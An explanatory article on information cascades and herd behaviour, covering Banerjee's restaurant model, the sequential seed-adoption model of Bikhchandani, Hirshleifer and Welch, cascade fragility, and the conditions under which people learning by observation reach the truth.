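# Information cascades and herding when people see what others do but not how it turns out

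## What is an information cascade?

An information cascade occurs when the choices a person has seen others make outweigh their own evidence, so their best choice is the same whichever option that evidence favors. Economists developed the idea to explain how sensible people choosing one after another, each with some useful evidence, can settle on the worse of two options and keep choosing it.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, illustrated it with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people want dinner and know little about either place. Based on the information they all share, there is a 51 per cent chance that A is better and a 49 per cent chance that B is. Each diner also has a private signal, a piece of evidence about the right choice that only one decision maker has, such as a friend's remark. Signals can be wrong, and all hundred are equally reliable.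 The diners arrive one at a time, and each can see where the earlier ones went. Ninety-nine of them have signals that favour B, but the one whose signal favours A arrives first.

That diner goes to A. The second diner sees this and infers that the first had a signal for A. The second diner's own signal is for B, but the two signals are equally reliable and cancel out. That leaves the 51 to 49 starting odds in favor of A, so the second diner goes there too. A second diner with a signal for A would have made the same choice, so the third diner learns nothing from it. The third diner is in the same position as the second and also goes to A, whatever their own signal, as does everyone after that. All hundred eat at A, although anyone who could pool the hundred signals would be almost sure that B was better.

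The mistake can happen even when the signals are less lopsided, because once the first diner has gone to A, the rest follow regardless of their own signals. If B is better and each signal is right two times in three, the first diner has a one in three chance of getting a signal for A, and whenever that happens the whole line ends up in the wrong restaurant.

### Cascades, herds and the two papers of 1992

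An anonymous referee suggested the restaurant example to Banerjee, whose paper came out in August 1992. Two months later, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) published the same basic insight, which they had reached independently, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Earlier drafts of both papers go back to 1989. Banerjee was mainly interested in the waste of information, while the other three wanted to know why mass behaviour that looks settled can change so suddenly.

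The two papers also named the phenomenon differently. Bikhchandani and his co-authors called it an "informational cascade". Banerjee called it "herd behavior", meaning that people do what everyone else does even when their private information suggests something quite different. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of thirty years of work, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) treat the two terms as essentially synonymous, but prefer "cascade" because economists have since used "herding" for several other things.

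In the survey's usage, a herd is a run in which everyone from some point on makes the same choice. A person is in a cascade if they would have made the same choice with a different signal. Suppose the diners could not see one another and all hundred happened to hold signals for A. They would all eat at A and so form a herd, but nobody would be in a cascade, because any one of them would have gone to B on the opposite signal. A cascade can also end after one person, without a herd forming, if the next in line has much better evidence and acts on it. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showed that in some settings herds must form although cascades may never arise.

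An onlooker who sees a herd usually cannot tell whether it is also a cascade, because the onlooker does not know what each person privately knew. To distinguish the two, Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, elicited their subjects' beliefs as well as observing their choices. Neither a herd nor a cascade is necessarily an error. If A had been the better restaurant, the same reasoning would have led all hundred people to the right choice.

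### Counting signals

How much one signal should change a diner's belief depends on its precision, p, the probability that the signal is correct. Precision ranges from one half, where the signal is no more informative than a coin toss, to one, where it is always correct.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse at 7 to 5 to win has a 7 in 12 chance. Bayes' rule is the rule of probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) includes a version of it that needs only a multiplication:

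new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A diner gets a signal for A with probability p if A is better and with probability 1 − p if B is better. A signal for A therefore multiplies the odds on A by p/(1 − p), and a signal for B divides them by the same amount. After m signals for A and n signals for B,

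odds on A = (51/49) × (p/(1 − p))^(m − n)

Only the difference between the number of signals for A and the number for B matters. Five signals for A and four for B support A exactly as strongly as a single signal for A.

If p is two thirds, each signal doubles or halves the odds on A. The first diner, with one signal for A, puts those odds at about 2.08 to 1, a probability of 68 per cent. The second diner infers that signal but has one for B, which cancels it and returns the odds to 51 to 49. Someone who could read all hundred signals would halve the odds on A a net 98 times and conclude that B was better at odds of roughly 3 × 10^29 to 1. Even if p were only 0.55, the pooled evidence would favour B by more than 300 million to 1.

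Precision has to exceed 0.51 in this example. With anything weaker, the first diner would go to A on the starting odds alone, whatever their signal, and the cascade would begin with them. Because the starting odds slightly favour A, one early choice of A is enough to set off a cascade, whereas B needs two. If the first diner had gone to B, the second would still have followed their own signal. A second signal for B would have led them to B, while a signal for A would have cancelled the first diner's signal and left the starting odds to decide for A. The third diner would have chosen B regardless of their own signal only if the first two had both chosen B.

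The social belief, as distinct from the diners' own beliefs, is the probability an outsider would assign to "A is better" from seeing past choices alone. In the example with p at two thirds, the social belief starts at 51 per cent, rises to 68 per cent when the first diner goes to A, and then stops. The ninety-nine later choices add nothing to it, since those diners would have gone to A whatever their own signals. Wolitzky (2022), in *Observational Learning and Herd Behavior*, a lecture at MIT, stresses that rational people do not become more and more convinced as the herd grows. The hundredth diner, holding a signal for B, rates A at 51 per cent, just as the second one did. A passer-by who treated the hundred choices as independent recommendations would be badly misled, but the theory assumes that no diner makes this mistake.

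### What a newcomer can see

Everything so far assumes that diners see only where others went. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2003) distinguishes influence through words, through seeing other people's actions, and through seeing the results of those actions. In the restaurant example, these correspond to hearing other diners' signals, seeing which restaurant they enter, and seeing their faces as they leave.

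If diners could see each other's signals, they would soon correct the error. The second diner would still go to A, but the third would see one signal for A and one for B, add their own for B, and go to B. Bikhchandani and colleagues compared the two arrangements in their 1992 paper. Until a cascade starts, people who see only actions behave exactly like people who see signals. Once it starts, people who see only actions learn nothing new from them. People who see signals keep learning, even from someone who acts against their own signal, so a long enough run of contrary signals eventually changes everyone's choice.

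Asking people what they know sometimes works as a remedy, but there are reasons not to rely on it. Banerjee observes that if people gain even slightly when others choose as they did, they all have a motive to claim a signal that matched their choice. Bikhchandani and his co-authors cite the proverb that actions speak louder than words, and suggest that actions may be the most credible evidence available even though they are also the least informative.

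Seeing results gives people evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's prior opinion. A diner who leaves A looking disappointed, for example, reveals something about the food itself. In Banerjee's model, nobody learns whether an option works until everyone has chosen, so this evidence comes too late to affect their choices. Earlier results can overturn a mistaken cascade, though Hirshleifer and Teoh caution that they may not.

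### Why choices carry so little

A choice between a few options reveals little about how sure the chooser is. A diner who is 51 per cent sure of restaurant A and one who is 99 per cent sure both go to A, and the people behind them cannot tell the two apart. Banerjee contrasts this with a setting in which people take turns to guess an unknown number, each with a noisy reading of it, and lose more the further off they are. Each guess shifts a little with the guesser's own reading, so later people can work out the reading from the guess, and the guesses converge on the true number. Herding of the restaurant kind requires discrete options. Investors who can put in any sum they like reveal more of what they know than investors who must accept or reject a whole project. Banerjee notes that there are often practical reasons why people cannot fine-tune a choice, such as machines coming in only a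 few sizes.

Each diner is also choosing for themselves, without considering what the people behind them could learn from the choice. If the second diner had followed their own signal and gone to B, their chance of eating at the better restaurant would have dropped from 51 to 49 per cent. The third diner would then have known that the first two signals disagreed and would have followed their own signal to B. The rest of the line would have done the same, so the second diner's choice would have redirected all ninety-eight people behind them. But the second diner has no selfish reason to give up two percentage points, and so their signal is, in Wolitzky's phrase, "lost to society". Economists use the term information externality for the loss to later people when someone's choice does not reveal what that person knew.

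### Other reasons for doing the same thing

People act alike for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with cascades. The simplest is that they have all seen the same public evidence. If a critic had panned restaurant B in that morning's paper, a hundred diners might well have gone to restaurant A without looking at what the others chose. Hirshleifer and Teoh call this clustering and exclude it from their definition of herding because the people involved don't influence each other.

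People may also gain directly from matching what others do. An email account is of little use until other people have one, and a driver does best to use the same side of the road as everyone else. Economists call such gains payoff externalities. Diners, if anything, lose by choosing the same restaurant as others, because a crowd means a wait for a table. People may also conform because those who step out of line are punished, as when a dictatorship jails dissidents, or simply because they like fitting in, which is how Bikhchandani and colleagues explain the fashion for bell-bottom jeans.

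Herding out of concern for reputation is harder to separate from a cascade, because in both cases people set their own information aside. A manager may copy other managers to look competent to an employer, a motive that Scharfstein and Stein modelled in 1990. Banerjee accepted that this was common, especially in asset markets, but thought that people deciding how many children to have or how to vote had no such employer to impress. The diners herd even though they have nobody to impress and bear the whole consequence of their choice.

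Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch proposed that an outsider could distinguish a cascade from other kinds of conformity by its brittleness. Conformity that rests on punishment, payoffs or a taste for fitting in becomes harder to reverse as more people join. In a cascade, the millionth adopter relies on the same thin evidence as the third, so a modest piece of public news can be enough to reverse everyone's choice. A sudden reversal after minor news is therefore evidence of a cascade, but not proof, because the other mechanisms can also produce one if people are already close to the tipping point.

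Another clue is copying that leaves the copier worse off in some way. Female sage grouse tend to choose mates that other females have chosen, although they have to wait longer for the popular males. In one experiment that the 1992 paper describes, more females entered an unattractive male's territory once a stuffed female stood on it. A benefit from choosing the same male as others can hardly explain this, but information might. However, the experiment cannot show that a female would have disregarded contrary evidence of her own, which is what separates a cascade from other imitation. Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people comparing the lengths of lines often went along with a group's wrong answer, leave a similar doubt. Many readers took them as a demonstration of social pressure, but the subjects may have reasoned that so many other people were probably right.

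Outside the laboratory, herding usually has more than one cause. When depositors queue to withdraw their money from a bank, they give others a reason to hurry, since the bank may run out of cash. They also suggest to others that they know something about the bank.

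## How can careful people who learn from each other all end up wrong?

The starting odds in the restaurant example slightly favoured A, but a group can go wrong without that lean. In the model that Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published in 1992, the two options start with equal odds and everyone has an equally good signal, yet the group can still settle on the worse option and stay there.

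Suppose the farmers of a village decide one after another whether to adopt a new kind of seed or keep the old one. The new seed is equally likely to be better or worse, and everyone must choose before the harvest. Each farmer has one private signal, good or bad, which is correct with probability p. Farmers see every earlier choice but not the signals behind them. They care only about choosing correctly, and each knows that the others reason just as carefully. A farmer who finds the evidence balanced follows their own signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this tie rule in their survey, whereas in the 1992 paper an undecided person tosses a coin.

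### Two matching choices

Suppose each signal is right with probability p = 0.7, so that a good signal multiplies the odds that the new seed is better by 7/3 and a bad one divides them by 7/3. Ann, to use the survey's names, chooses first and has only her own signal. If it is good, she thinks the new seed has a 70 per cent chance of being better, and she adopts it. Everyone watching can work out her signal from her choice.

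Bob chooses next. Suppose Ann has adopted. If Bob's signal is also good, the two together give a probability of 84.5 per cent, and he adopts. If his signal is bad, it cancels Ann's, the odds return to even, and he rejects under the tie rule. Either way his choice matches his signal, so the others can infer his signal too.

If Ann and Bob chose differently, their signals cancel and Carol is where Ann was at the start. If both adopted, Carol knows of two good signals. A good signal of her own would raise the probability to 92.7 per cent, and a bad one would lower it to 70 per cent. She adopts either way, so she is in a cascade. If both had rejected, she would likewise reject whatever her own signal was.

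Like the third diner, Dan learns nothing from the person just ahead of him, so he adopts for the same reason as Carol. Everyone after him does the same, and the cascade never ends on its own.

The same thing happens after any balanced history, because only the lead (adoptions minus rejections) matters. *Pessimism Traps and Algorithmic Interventions* (2024) treats the lead as a random walk that steps towards the truth with probability p and away from it with probability 1 − p. While the lead is −1, 0 or 1, each person follows their own signal. Once it reaches 2 or −2, a cascade begins. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, Ohio State University's lecture notes on the 1992 paper, compares this to deuce in tennis, where play continues until someone is two points ahead. A newcomer can work out the lead from the running totals, without knowing who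 chose when.

### How often the crowd is wrong

The probabilities are easy to find if the farmers are taken in pairs. Both members of a pair have correct signals with probability p², both have incorrect ones with probability (1 − p)², and they have different ones with probability 2p(1 − p). A pair that disagrees leaves everything as it was. The cascade therefore begins after the first pair that agrees, and the chance that none has begun after k pairs is

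P(no cascade after 2k people) = (2p(1 − p))^k

The cascade is correct if the first pair to agree was right:

P(cascade is correct) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

When p is 0.7, the chance that no cascade has begun is 42 per cent after two people, 18 per cent after four and 1.3 per cent after ten. On average, 2/(1 − 2p + 2p²) people choose by their own signals before a cascade begins, which is about 3.4 people in this case. The average stays below four however weak the signals are.

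The cascade is wrong 15.5 per cent of the time. A farmer deciding alone would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so people far down the line gain a good deal from watching others. But if 11 farmers pooled their signals and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 7.8 per cent of the time, and 101 farmers would be wrong less than 0.01 per cent of the time. A village of 101 farmers therefore has enough evidence to be nearly certain, but it uses the signals of only three or four of them.

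| Signal precision (p) | One person alone is wrong | The cascade is wrong | A majority of 11 pooled signals is wrong | Average number of signals used before a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 45% | 40.1% | 36.7% | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 30.8% | 24.7% | 3.8 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 15.5% | 7.8% | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 5.9% | 1.2% | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.2% | 0.03% | 2.4 |

Cascades do the most harm when each person's signal is weak, because weak signals are the ones a group most needs to pool. If each signal is right 51 per cent of the time, the cascade is right 52 per cent of the time, even if ten thousand people join it. The majority of those ten thousand signals would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

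Each of the first four farmers is as likely to be right seeing only earlier choices as they would be seeing all the earlier signals. The fifth is wrong 18.1 per cent of the time, compared with 16.3 per cent if they could see the signals. The gap then widens, because the error rate levels off at 15.5 per cent for farmers who see only choices but keeps falling towards zero for those who see signals.

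These figures depend on the tie rule. Cascades form whether people break ties by following their own signal or by tossing a coin, and Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, describe the rules as a minor difference between models that all behave alike. But the coin toss makes wrong cascades much more common. If Ann has adopted and Bob's signal is bad, he still adopts half the time under the coin toss, so two adoptions start a cascade more often but are weaker evidence. With p at 0.7, the chance of a wrong cascade rises from 15.5 to 24.7 per cent, not much below the 30 per cent chance that someone who ignores everyone else is wrong.

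### The same signals in a different order

Suppose the first four farmers have two good signals and two bad ones. The whole village adopts if the signals come in the order good, good, bad, bad, and rejects if they come in the order bad, bad, good, good. In the other four possible orders, the first two signals cancel out, as do the next two, so the fifth farmer has only their own signal to go on, just as the first did. Anyone who could see all four signals would find the evidence evenly split in all six cases.

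Economists call this path dependence, meaning that the outcome of a process depends on the order of early events, even when that order has no bearing on which outcome is better. It makes a group's behaviour hard to predict from the merits of the options. Two villages with equally good soil and equally careful farmers may settle on different seeds, even though neither culture nor climate explains the difference. Banerjee draws a similar conclusion from his own model. If the same people played the same game several times, the crowd would settle on different options, depending on what the first few people happened to know.

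Bikhchandani and colleagues offered American presidential primaries as a possible example of a cascade. In 1976 Jimmy Carter, then little known, concentrated on the Iowa caucus, which came before the first primary, and his success there helped him win the nomination. The researchers saw Super Tuesday, when many southern states vote together, as an attempt to escape the effects of voting in sequence. They also cited surveys in which people who saw a candidate doing well in the polls went on to rate that candidate more warmly. A wish to back a winner could explain a changed vote, but it explains a warmer opinion less easily. But early winners also attract money and press coverage, which may persuade later voters without any cascade.

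### Why the evidence stops at two signals

Once a cascade on the new seed has begun, the social belief stays at 84.5 per cent. That is also the probability that the cascade is correct, so an outsider who knew the model would have the right amount of confidence in it. The farmers know that they may all be wrong, but they still choose the new seed because each of them, individually, has no better choice.

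The social belief can never be stronger than two signals. A choice adds at most one signal's worth of evidence, and only if the chooser was still using their own signal. People stop using their own signals once the social belief is stronger than one signal, so the last informative choice starts from a social belief worth at most one signal and raises it to at most two. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this the Two-Signal Principle. When signals vary in strength, the limit is two of the strongest signals anyone can receive. The principle does not apply if signal strength has no upper limit.

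A lot of contrary evidence can therefore build up unseen. If the new seed is worse and the village has fallen into adopting it, about seven in ten of the farmers from Carol onwards have a bad signal. Each of those farmers correctly works out that the new seed has a 70 per cent chance of being better, given what they can see. None of them can tell that most of the others have bad signals too.

The 1992 paper proves that a cascade is almost certain to begin eventually if the number of possible signals is finite and the signals and options meet some mild conditions. The proof is by contradiction. If people far down the line were still using their own signals, the choices ahead of them would contain so much evidence that the truth would be almost plain, and one more signal could hardly affect anyone's choice. In practice, cascades usually begin after the first few choices, long before the crowd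 is nearly sure to be right.

### What one contrary public signal does

Suppose a hundred farmers have adopted the new seed in a cascade, and an agricultural station then announces a test result that everyone can see. The result is bad, and the test is exactly as reliable as one farmer's private signal. The hundred adoptions are worth two good signals, of which the announcement cancels one, so the odds on the new seed fall from (7/3)² to 7/3. The next farmer now has a real decision to make:

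- With a good signal, the odds return to (7/3)², and the farmer adopts.
- With a bad signal, the odds fall to 1, and under the tie rule the farmer rejects.

The farmer's choice depends on their own signal again, so the cascade has broken, no matter how many farmers had joined it. Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade fragile if it could break like this, meaning that one public signal, no better than a private one, could make the next person's choice depend on their own private signal.

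A broken cascade may form again. After the announcement the lead is effectively one, and the random walk resumes from there. If the new seed is worse, the village has a 59 per cent chance of ending in a cascade of rejection and a 41 per cent chance of returning to a cascade of adoption. If the new seed is better, so that the announcement was misleading, the village returns to adopting it 95 per cent of the time. A single piece of public news is therefore more likely to overturn a wrong cascade than a right one, though it may fail to do so.

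Under the tie rule used here, a contrary public signal breaks the cascade only if it is at least as precise as a private one. If it were weaker, a farmer with a bad private signal would still slightly favour adopting. When undecided people toss coins instead, a less precise public signal is enough, because the second adoption may have resulted from a toss. With p at 0.7, that signal only has to be right more than 56.7 per cent of the time.

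Repeated public signals have a much larger effect. A numerical example in the 1992 paper assumes that signals are right 75 per cent of the time and that ties are broken by a coin toss. With no public signals, a line of a thousand people ends in the correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98. If public signals keep arriving, people eventually settle on the right choice.

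People may abandon a cascade merely because they suspect that conditions have changed. In another of the paper's examples, signals are right 90 per cent of the time, and after the hundredth person there is a one in ten chance that the better option is redrawn at random. Half of those draws leave the better option the same, so the right choice changes only 5 per cent of the time. Yet the crowd changes its behaviour more than 9.35 per cent of the time. Because conditions may have changed, people can infer less from past choices and so use their own signals again. A few misleading signals can then start a new cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues proposed this as an explanation for fads that come and go for no visible reason.

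They also describe a real case of changing seed, in which they suggest a wrong cascade may have given way to a right one. Among 84 growers in a New Mexico village, the share planting a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, then fell to 3 per cent in 1949. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old corn, but the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. The speed of the reversal fits the cascade explanation, but the villagers may simply have tried the corn and disliked it, and the adoption figures don't show that anyone had earlier set aside evidence of their own.

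### What it would cost to be more useful to others

The information externality arises in the village as it did at the restaurants, but Carol would give up far more by being helpful than the two percentage points the second diner would have lost. Suppose she has seen two adoptions and has a bad signal. If she rejected the seed, and the others knew she was following her own signal, they would learn what it was. Farmers far behind her would then be wrong 15.5 per cent of the time, instead of 30 per cent if her signal stays hidden. But Carol's own chance of choosing correctly would fall from 70 to 30 per cent. The combined gains to the people behind her outweigh her loss once there are at least five of them.

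Peres and colleagues worked out how often people would need to behave like this more helpful Carol. In their version, some people ignore the crowd and follow their own signals, and nobody can tell who they are. Wrong cascades eventually break if such people keep turning up. But each of these people has a substantial chance of choosing wrongly, so the group is best off if they become rarer as the line grows. The ideal number of such people rises only with the logarithm of the length of the line.

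Because of this externality, better information at the front can leave the people behind worse off. Suppose everyone's signals are right 70 per cent of the time except Ann's. If hers are right 71 per cent of the time, Bob and everyone after him follow her even when their own signals disagree. The whole village then depends on one signal and is wrong 29 per cent of the time. If hers are right only 69 per cent of the time, Bob follows his own signal, later farmers learn from both of them, and people far down the line are wrong only about 20 per cent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues made the general point in 1992 and extended it to public announcements. A weak announcement before anyone has chosen can do harm, because it makes the early choices less informative. Once a cascade has begun, everyone should welcome public evidence, because choices are no longer informative.

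Tests that people choose to run can also make wrong cascades more likely. In *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2025), people can pay for a public test after seeing their private signals. A successful test proves that a particular state is true and earns the person who ran it a bounty. In one version of the model, testing gets rid of wrong cascades when that state is false but makes them more likely when it is true. Someone with a favourable signal, who would otherwise have adopted and started a correct cascade, runs the test instead. The test may fail even though the state is true, and the failure may lead later people to abandon the right choice. A larger bounty can increase the chance of both proof and a wrong cascade.

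### Banerjee's search for one right answer

Everyone in the village has a signal, but in the formal model behind Banerjee's restaurant story, each person has one only with probability α. The options are all the points on a line from 0 to 1. Exactly one point gives a reward, the same for everyone who picks it, and all the others give nothing, even those right beside it. A signal indicates one point, which is the right one with probability β and otherwise a point drawn at random from the whole line. People choose in turn and see the earlier choices, but not whether the people who made them had signals.

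Because the line has infinitely many points, two false signals never indicate the same one. If someone's signal matches a point that an earlier person chose because of a signal, both signals must be right. But people who see only the choices can't tell this kind of agreement from one in which someone without a signal copied someone who had one.

Banerjee adds three tie-breaking rules, chosen to make herding as rare as possible. Someone without a signal chooses 0 if everyone before them did. Someone who finds their own signal and another person's choice equally good follows the signal. Someone who finds several earlier choices equally good copies the one with the highest number.

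The first person follows their signal if they have one and otherwise chooses 0, which shows the others that they had nothing to go on. If the first person picked some other point, a second person without a signal copies it. A second person with a different signal has two equally reliable pointers and, by the tie rule, follows their own. Now suppose that the first two have chosen the same point, x, and the third has a signal for a different point, y. The third person knows that the first had a signal, which was as likely to be right as their own. The second person's agreement tips the balance. If x is right, the second may have had a correct signal for it or may have had no signal and copied. If y is right, the second can only have copied. Dividing the probability of one case by that of the other gives

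P(x is right) / P(y is right) = 1 + αβ/(1 − α)

This is always greater than one, so the third person abandons y and follows the other two. If α and β are both one half, x is right with probability 3/7, y with probability 2/7, and neither with probability 2/7. So x is the third person's best choice, even though it is wrong with probability 4/7.

Everyone after that also chooses x, unless their signal indicates a point that someone has already chosen. If x is wrong and nobody has yet chosen the right point, nobody ever will. Later people will receive correct signals, but they will all discard them because nobody before them has chosen the point those signals indicate.

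More than one wrong point may come up before the herd forms, since a run of informed people may each follow a different signal. The run ends with the first person who has no signal and therefore copies someone. If nobody in the run had a correct signal, the right point is lost for good. Adding up the probabilities for runs of every length gives

P(nobody ever finds the right option) = (1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β))

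If half of people receive a signal (α) and half of signals are correct (β), the probability of a wrong herd is one third. This holds however many people take part, even though a quarter of them receive a correct signal. The probability approaches one as β gets smaller. It falls to zero if everyone has a signal, because nobody then copies for lack of one, and any two people who agree must be right. Wrong herds in this model therefore depend on imitators whom others can mistake for people acting on their own signals. In the village, by contrast, two informed people can agree and both be wrong.

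One objection is that the first person to find a good option often earns more than the people who follow, as with a patent or a scientific discovery. Banerjee considered a version of his model with a larger prize for being first. A slightly larger prize changes nothing. With a bigger one, it takes a larger crowd to make people with signals give in and follow, and very large prizes could end herding. He doubted that societies could usually arrange such prizes, since patents vary in how much protection they give and nobody can pay diners for originality.

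Suppose instead that the first twenty people choose without seeing one another, and everyone else then sees all twenty choices. Those with signals follow them, and the others pick points at random. If two of the twenty choose the same point, it must be the right one, and everyone afterwards chooses it. With α and β at one half, the chance of at least two correct signals among the twenty is 97.6 per cent. In a population of a thousand, each person would then have at least a 96 per cent chance of choosing correctly, averaged over every place in the line. If everyone watches from the start, the chance is at most 67 per cent, so people who did not yet know their places would all prefer that the first twenty choose without seeing one another.

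The village could gain from the same arrangement. If the first eleven farmers chose without seeing one another's choices, they would make about 1.1 more mistakes in total. Everyone after them could follow the majority of the eleven and be wrong at most 7.8 per cent of the time instead of 15.5, so by the fifteenth farmer after them, the mistakes avoided would outnumber the extra ones. Committees and regulators can use the same idea, but they have to agree to it early. Banerjee's result holds only before people know their places in line. Once they do, the twentieth person would much rather see the earlier choices, since choosing without them gives only a one in four chance of being right.

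## When do cascades fail to form, and when do they break?

The village farmers' choices hide what they know because they can only adopt or reject. If each farmer could choose what share of a field to plant with the new seed, the cascade would disappear. Suppose the ideal share is 1 if the new seed is better and 0 if it is worse, and a farmer's loss is the square of the distance from the ideal. The share with the lowest expected loss then equals the farmer's probability that the new seed is better. With signals that are right 70 per cent of the time, Ann plants 70 per cent of her field after a good signal and 30 per cent after a bad one. If she plants 70 per cent, Bob plants 84.5 per cent after a good signal and 50 per cent after a bad one. Each farmer's share reveals their signal, so the village eventually becomes almost certain of the truth.

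Lee (1993), in *On the convergence of informational cascades*, worked out which sets of options allow this. With signals like the farmers', wrong cascades can form whenever the list of options is finite, because at least one option is then best over a whole range of beliefs, as Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their survey. Ali later called choices "responsive" if they shift with even a small change in belief, and showed that responsive choices lead a group to the truth whatever kind of signals people receive.

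A cascade can still form on a continuous scale if the scale is capped. Suppose the farmers must keep a quarter of every field for the old seed. A farmer who is 80 per cent sure of the new seed and one who is 95 per cent sure both plant three quarters of the field with it. Once good signals outnumber bad ones by three, even a farmer who then gets a bad signal is 84.5 per cent sure, so everyone plants three quarters and a cascade begins. The scale has no such limit at the bottom, so no cascade forms there. If the new seed is worse, a wrong cascade forms with probability (3/7)³, or 7.9 per cent, compared with 15.5 per cent when farmers can only adopt or reject.

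More options usually help prevent mistaken herds, but Banerjee's model had infinitely many and still produced herds, because a near miss earned nothing and so nobody gained by adjusting a choice slightly. Eyster and Rabin (2010) derived a ceiling on how often careful people can herd on the wrong extreme. If the strongest contrary signal makes its holder 95 per cent sure, the ceiling is about 5 per cent with two options and about 1 per cent with four evenly spaced ones. An extra option can also do harm if it is an attractive compromise that people settle on before using their own signals.

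### Signals that are occasionally overwhelming

Even with only two options, a cascade cannot last if someone occasionally has evidence strong enough to make them act against it. Signals are bounded if there is a limit to how sure a signal alone can make anyone. They are unbounded if, for any level of certainty short of 100 per cent, there is some chance that a signal alone will make someone surer than that, in either direction.

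Suppose each farmer's signal is a reading s between 0 and 1. If its probability density is 1/2 + s when the new seed is better and 3/2 − s when it is worse, the highest reading is three times as likely when the seed is better. A farmer's own signal can then make them at most 75 per cent sure, so these signals are bounded. If the densities are 2s and 2 − 2s instead, a farmer with reading s believes the new seed is better with probability s. That probability can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, so these signals are unbounded. Such extreme readings are rare. Only about two farmers in a thousand get a reading above 0.999 when the new seed is better, and one in a million when it is worse.

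Smith and Sørensen, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2000, proved that with two possible states of the world, people who share the same aims and see all earlier choices are sure to settle on the right one if and only if signals are unbounded. The argument runs as follows:

1. The social belief must settle down. Its expected value after the next choice always equals its present value, and by the martingale convergence theorem any such quantity between 0 and 1 converges.
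2. With bounded signals, it can settle short of certainty. Once it outweighs the strongest contrary signal, nobody defies the crowd and later choices add nothing, even if the crowd is wrong.
3. With unbounded signals, it cannot settle there. If it stayed at 90 per cent in favour of the new seed, farmers with readings below 0.1 would still reject. They make up 19 per cent of farmers if the seed is worse but only 1 per cent if it is better, so an onlooker could learn the truth by counting rejections. The belief would therefore keep moving.
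4. The belief must then approach 0 or 1. Someone who reasons correctly has no chance of becoming certain of a falsehood, so it approaches the truth.

A single rejection in step 3 would cut the social belief from 90 to 32 per cent, because everyone knows that only someone with a strong contrary reading would go against the crowd.

When signals are bounded, a crowd can also settle on one choice, possibly the wrong one, without a true cascade. In a limit cascade, the social belief moves ever closer to the point where people would ignore their own signals but never reaches it. A strong enough signal could still change anyone's choice, yet from some point on everyone chooses the same way, so an onlooker can't tell the result from a cascade. In an example from Smith and Sørensen, a signal s between 0 and 1 is uniformly distributed if the seed is worse and has density 1/2 + s if it is better. The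 strongest bad signal halves the odds that the seed is better, so a cascade of adoption would begin at odds of 2 to 1. Each adoption closes only a quarter of the remaining gap, so the odds never reach that point.

### Why learning can be too slow to matter

With the unbounded readings above, each adoption in an unbroken run adds 2 to the odds on the new seed, which start at 1 and rise to 3, 5, 7 and so on, reaching 21 to 1 after ten adoptions. If farmers could see one another's readings, each reading would typically multiply the odds by about 2.7 when the seed is better, and ten would bring them to around 22,000 to 1. Each choice reveals less as the crowd becomes surer, because fewer readings could change anyone's choice.

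Wrong runs can therefore last a long time. In this example, the chance that the first n farmers all choose wrongly is roughly 1/(πn), which is about 3 per cent for ten farmers and 0.3 per cent for a hundred. It falls so slowly that the expected wait for the first correct choice is infinite, even though a correct choice is certain to come. Rosenberg and Vieille found a general test, which Bikhchandani and colleagues report. Let F(q) be the probability that a person's own signal gives the truth a probability of at most q. The expected wait is finite only if the integral

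∫ dq / (1 − F(q))

is finite. Here 1 − F(q) is 1 − q², and the integral is infinite. In general, the wait is long when very strong correct signals are very rare.

No data could show whether signals are unbounded or have a very high limit. The survey treats either assumption as acceptable in applied work. For a group that has to decide within a few dozen choices, how often strong evidence turns up matters more than whether it is certain to turn up eventually.

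Unbounded signals help only if people get them. Suppose each farmer must pay a small fee for a signal. Bob has seen Ann adopt and knows that a bad signal would only bring him back to even odds, so he saves the fee and copies her. Everyone else does the same, so the whole village relies on Ann's signal, which is wrong 30 per cent of the time. This can happen with unbounded signals too, because once the crowd is well informed, another signal is unlikely to be worth even a small fee.

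### More than two possible truths

The requirement that signals be unbounded is very hard to meet when the world can be in more than two states. Suppose the coming season may be dry, normal or wet, numbered 1, 2 and 3, and each farmer's reading is the true number plus noise that follows a bell curve. A very low reading can make a farmer almost certain of a dry season, and a very high one almost certain of a wet season, but no reading can make a farmer almost certain of a normal season. If the three are equally likely at first and the noise has a standard deviation of one, the reading that most favours a normal season raises its probability from 33 to only 45 per cent.

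Kartik, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, showed that people may still learn what to do, depending on their preferences. Suppose one seed is better in dry seasons and another in normal and wet ones. A farmer wrongly using the first seed only needs to learn that the season won't be dry, and a high enough reading is convincing evidence of that. But if a hardy seed is better in both dry and wet seasons and a delicate one is better in normal seasons, the village can get stuck with the hardy seed, because no reading is strong enough evidence of a normal season.

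Their condition for learning, excludability, requires that for any two actions, some signal could make a person almost certain that the first is better than the second, and some other signal the reverse. It is enough that someone can always rule out a wrong action, even if nobody can identify the best one from their own evidence. With two states these requirements are equivalent, so earlier work did not separate them.

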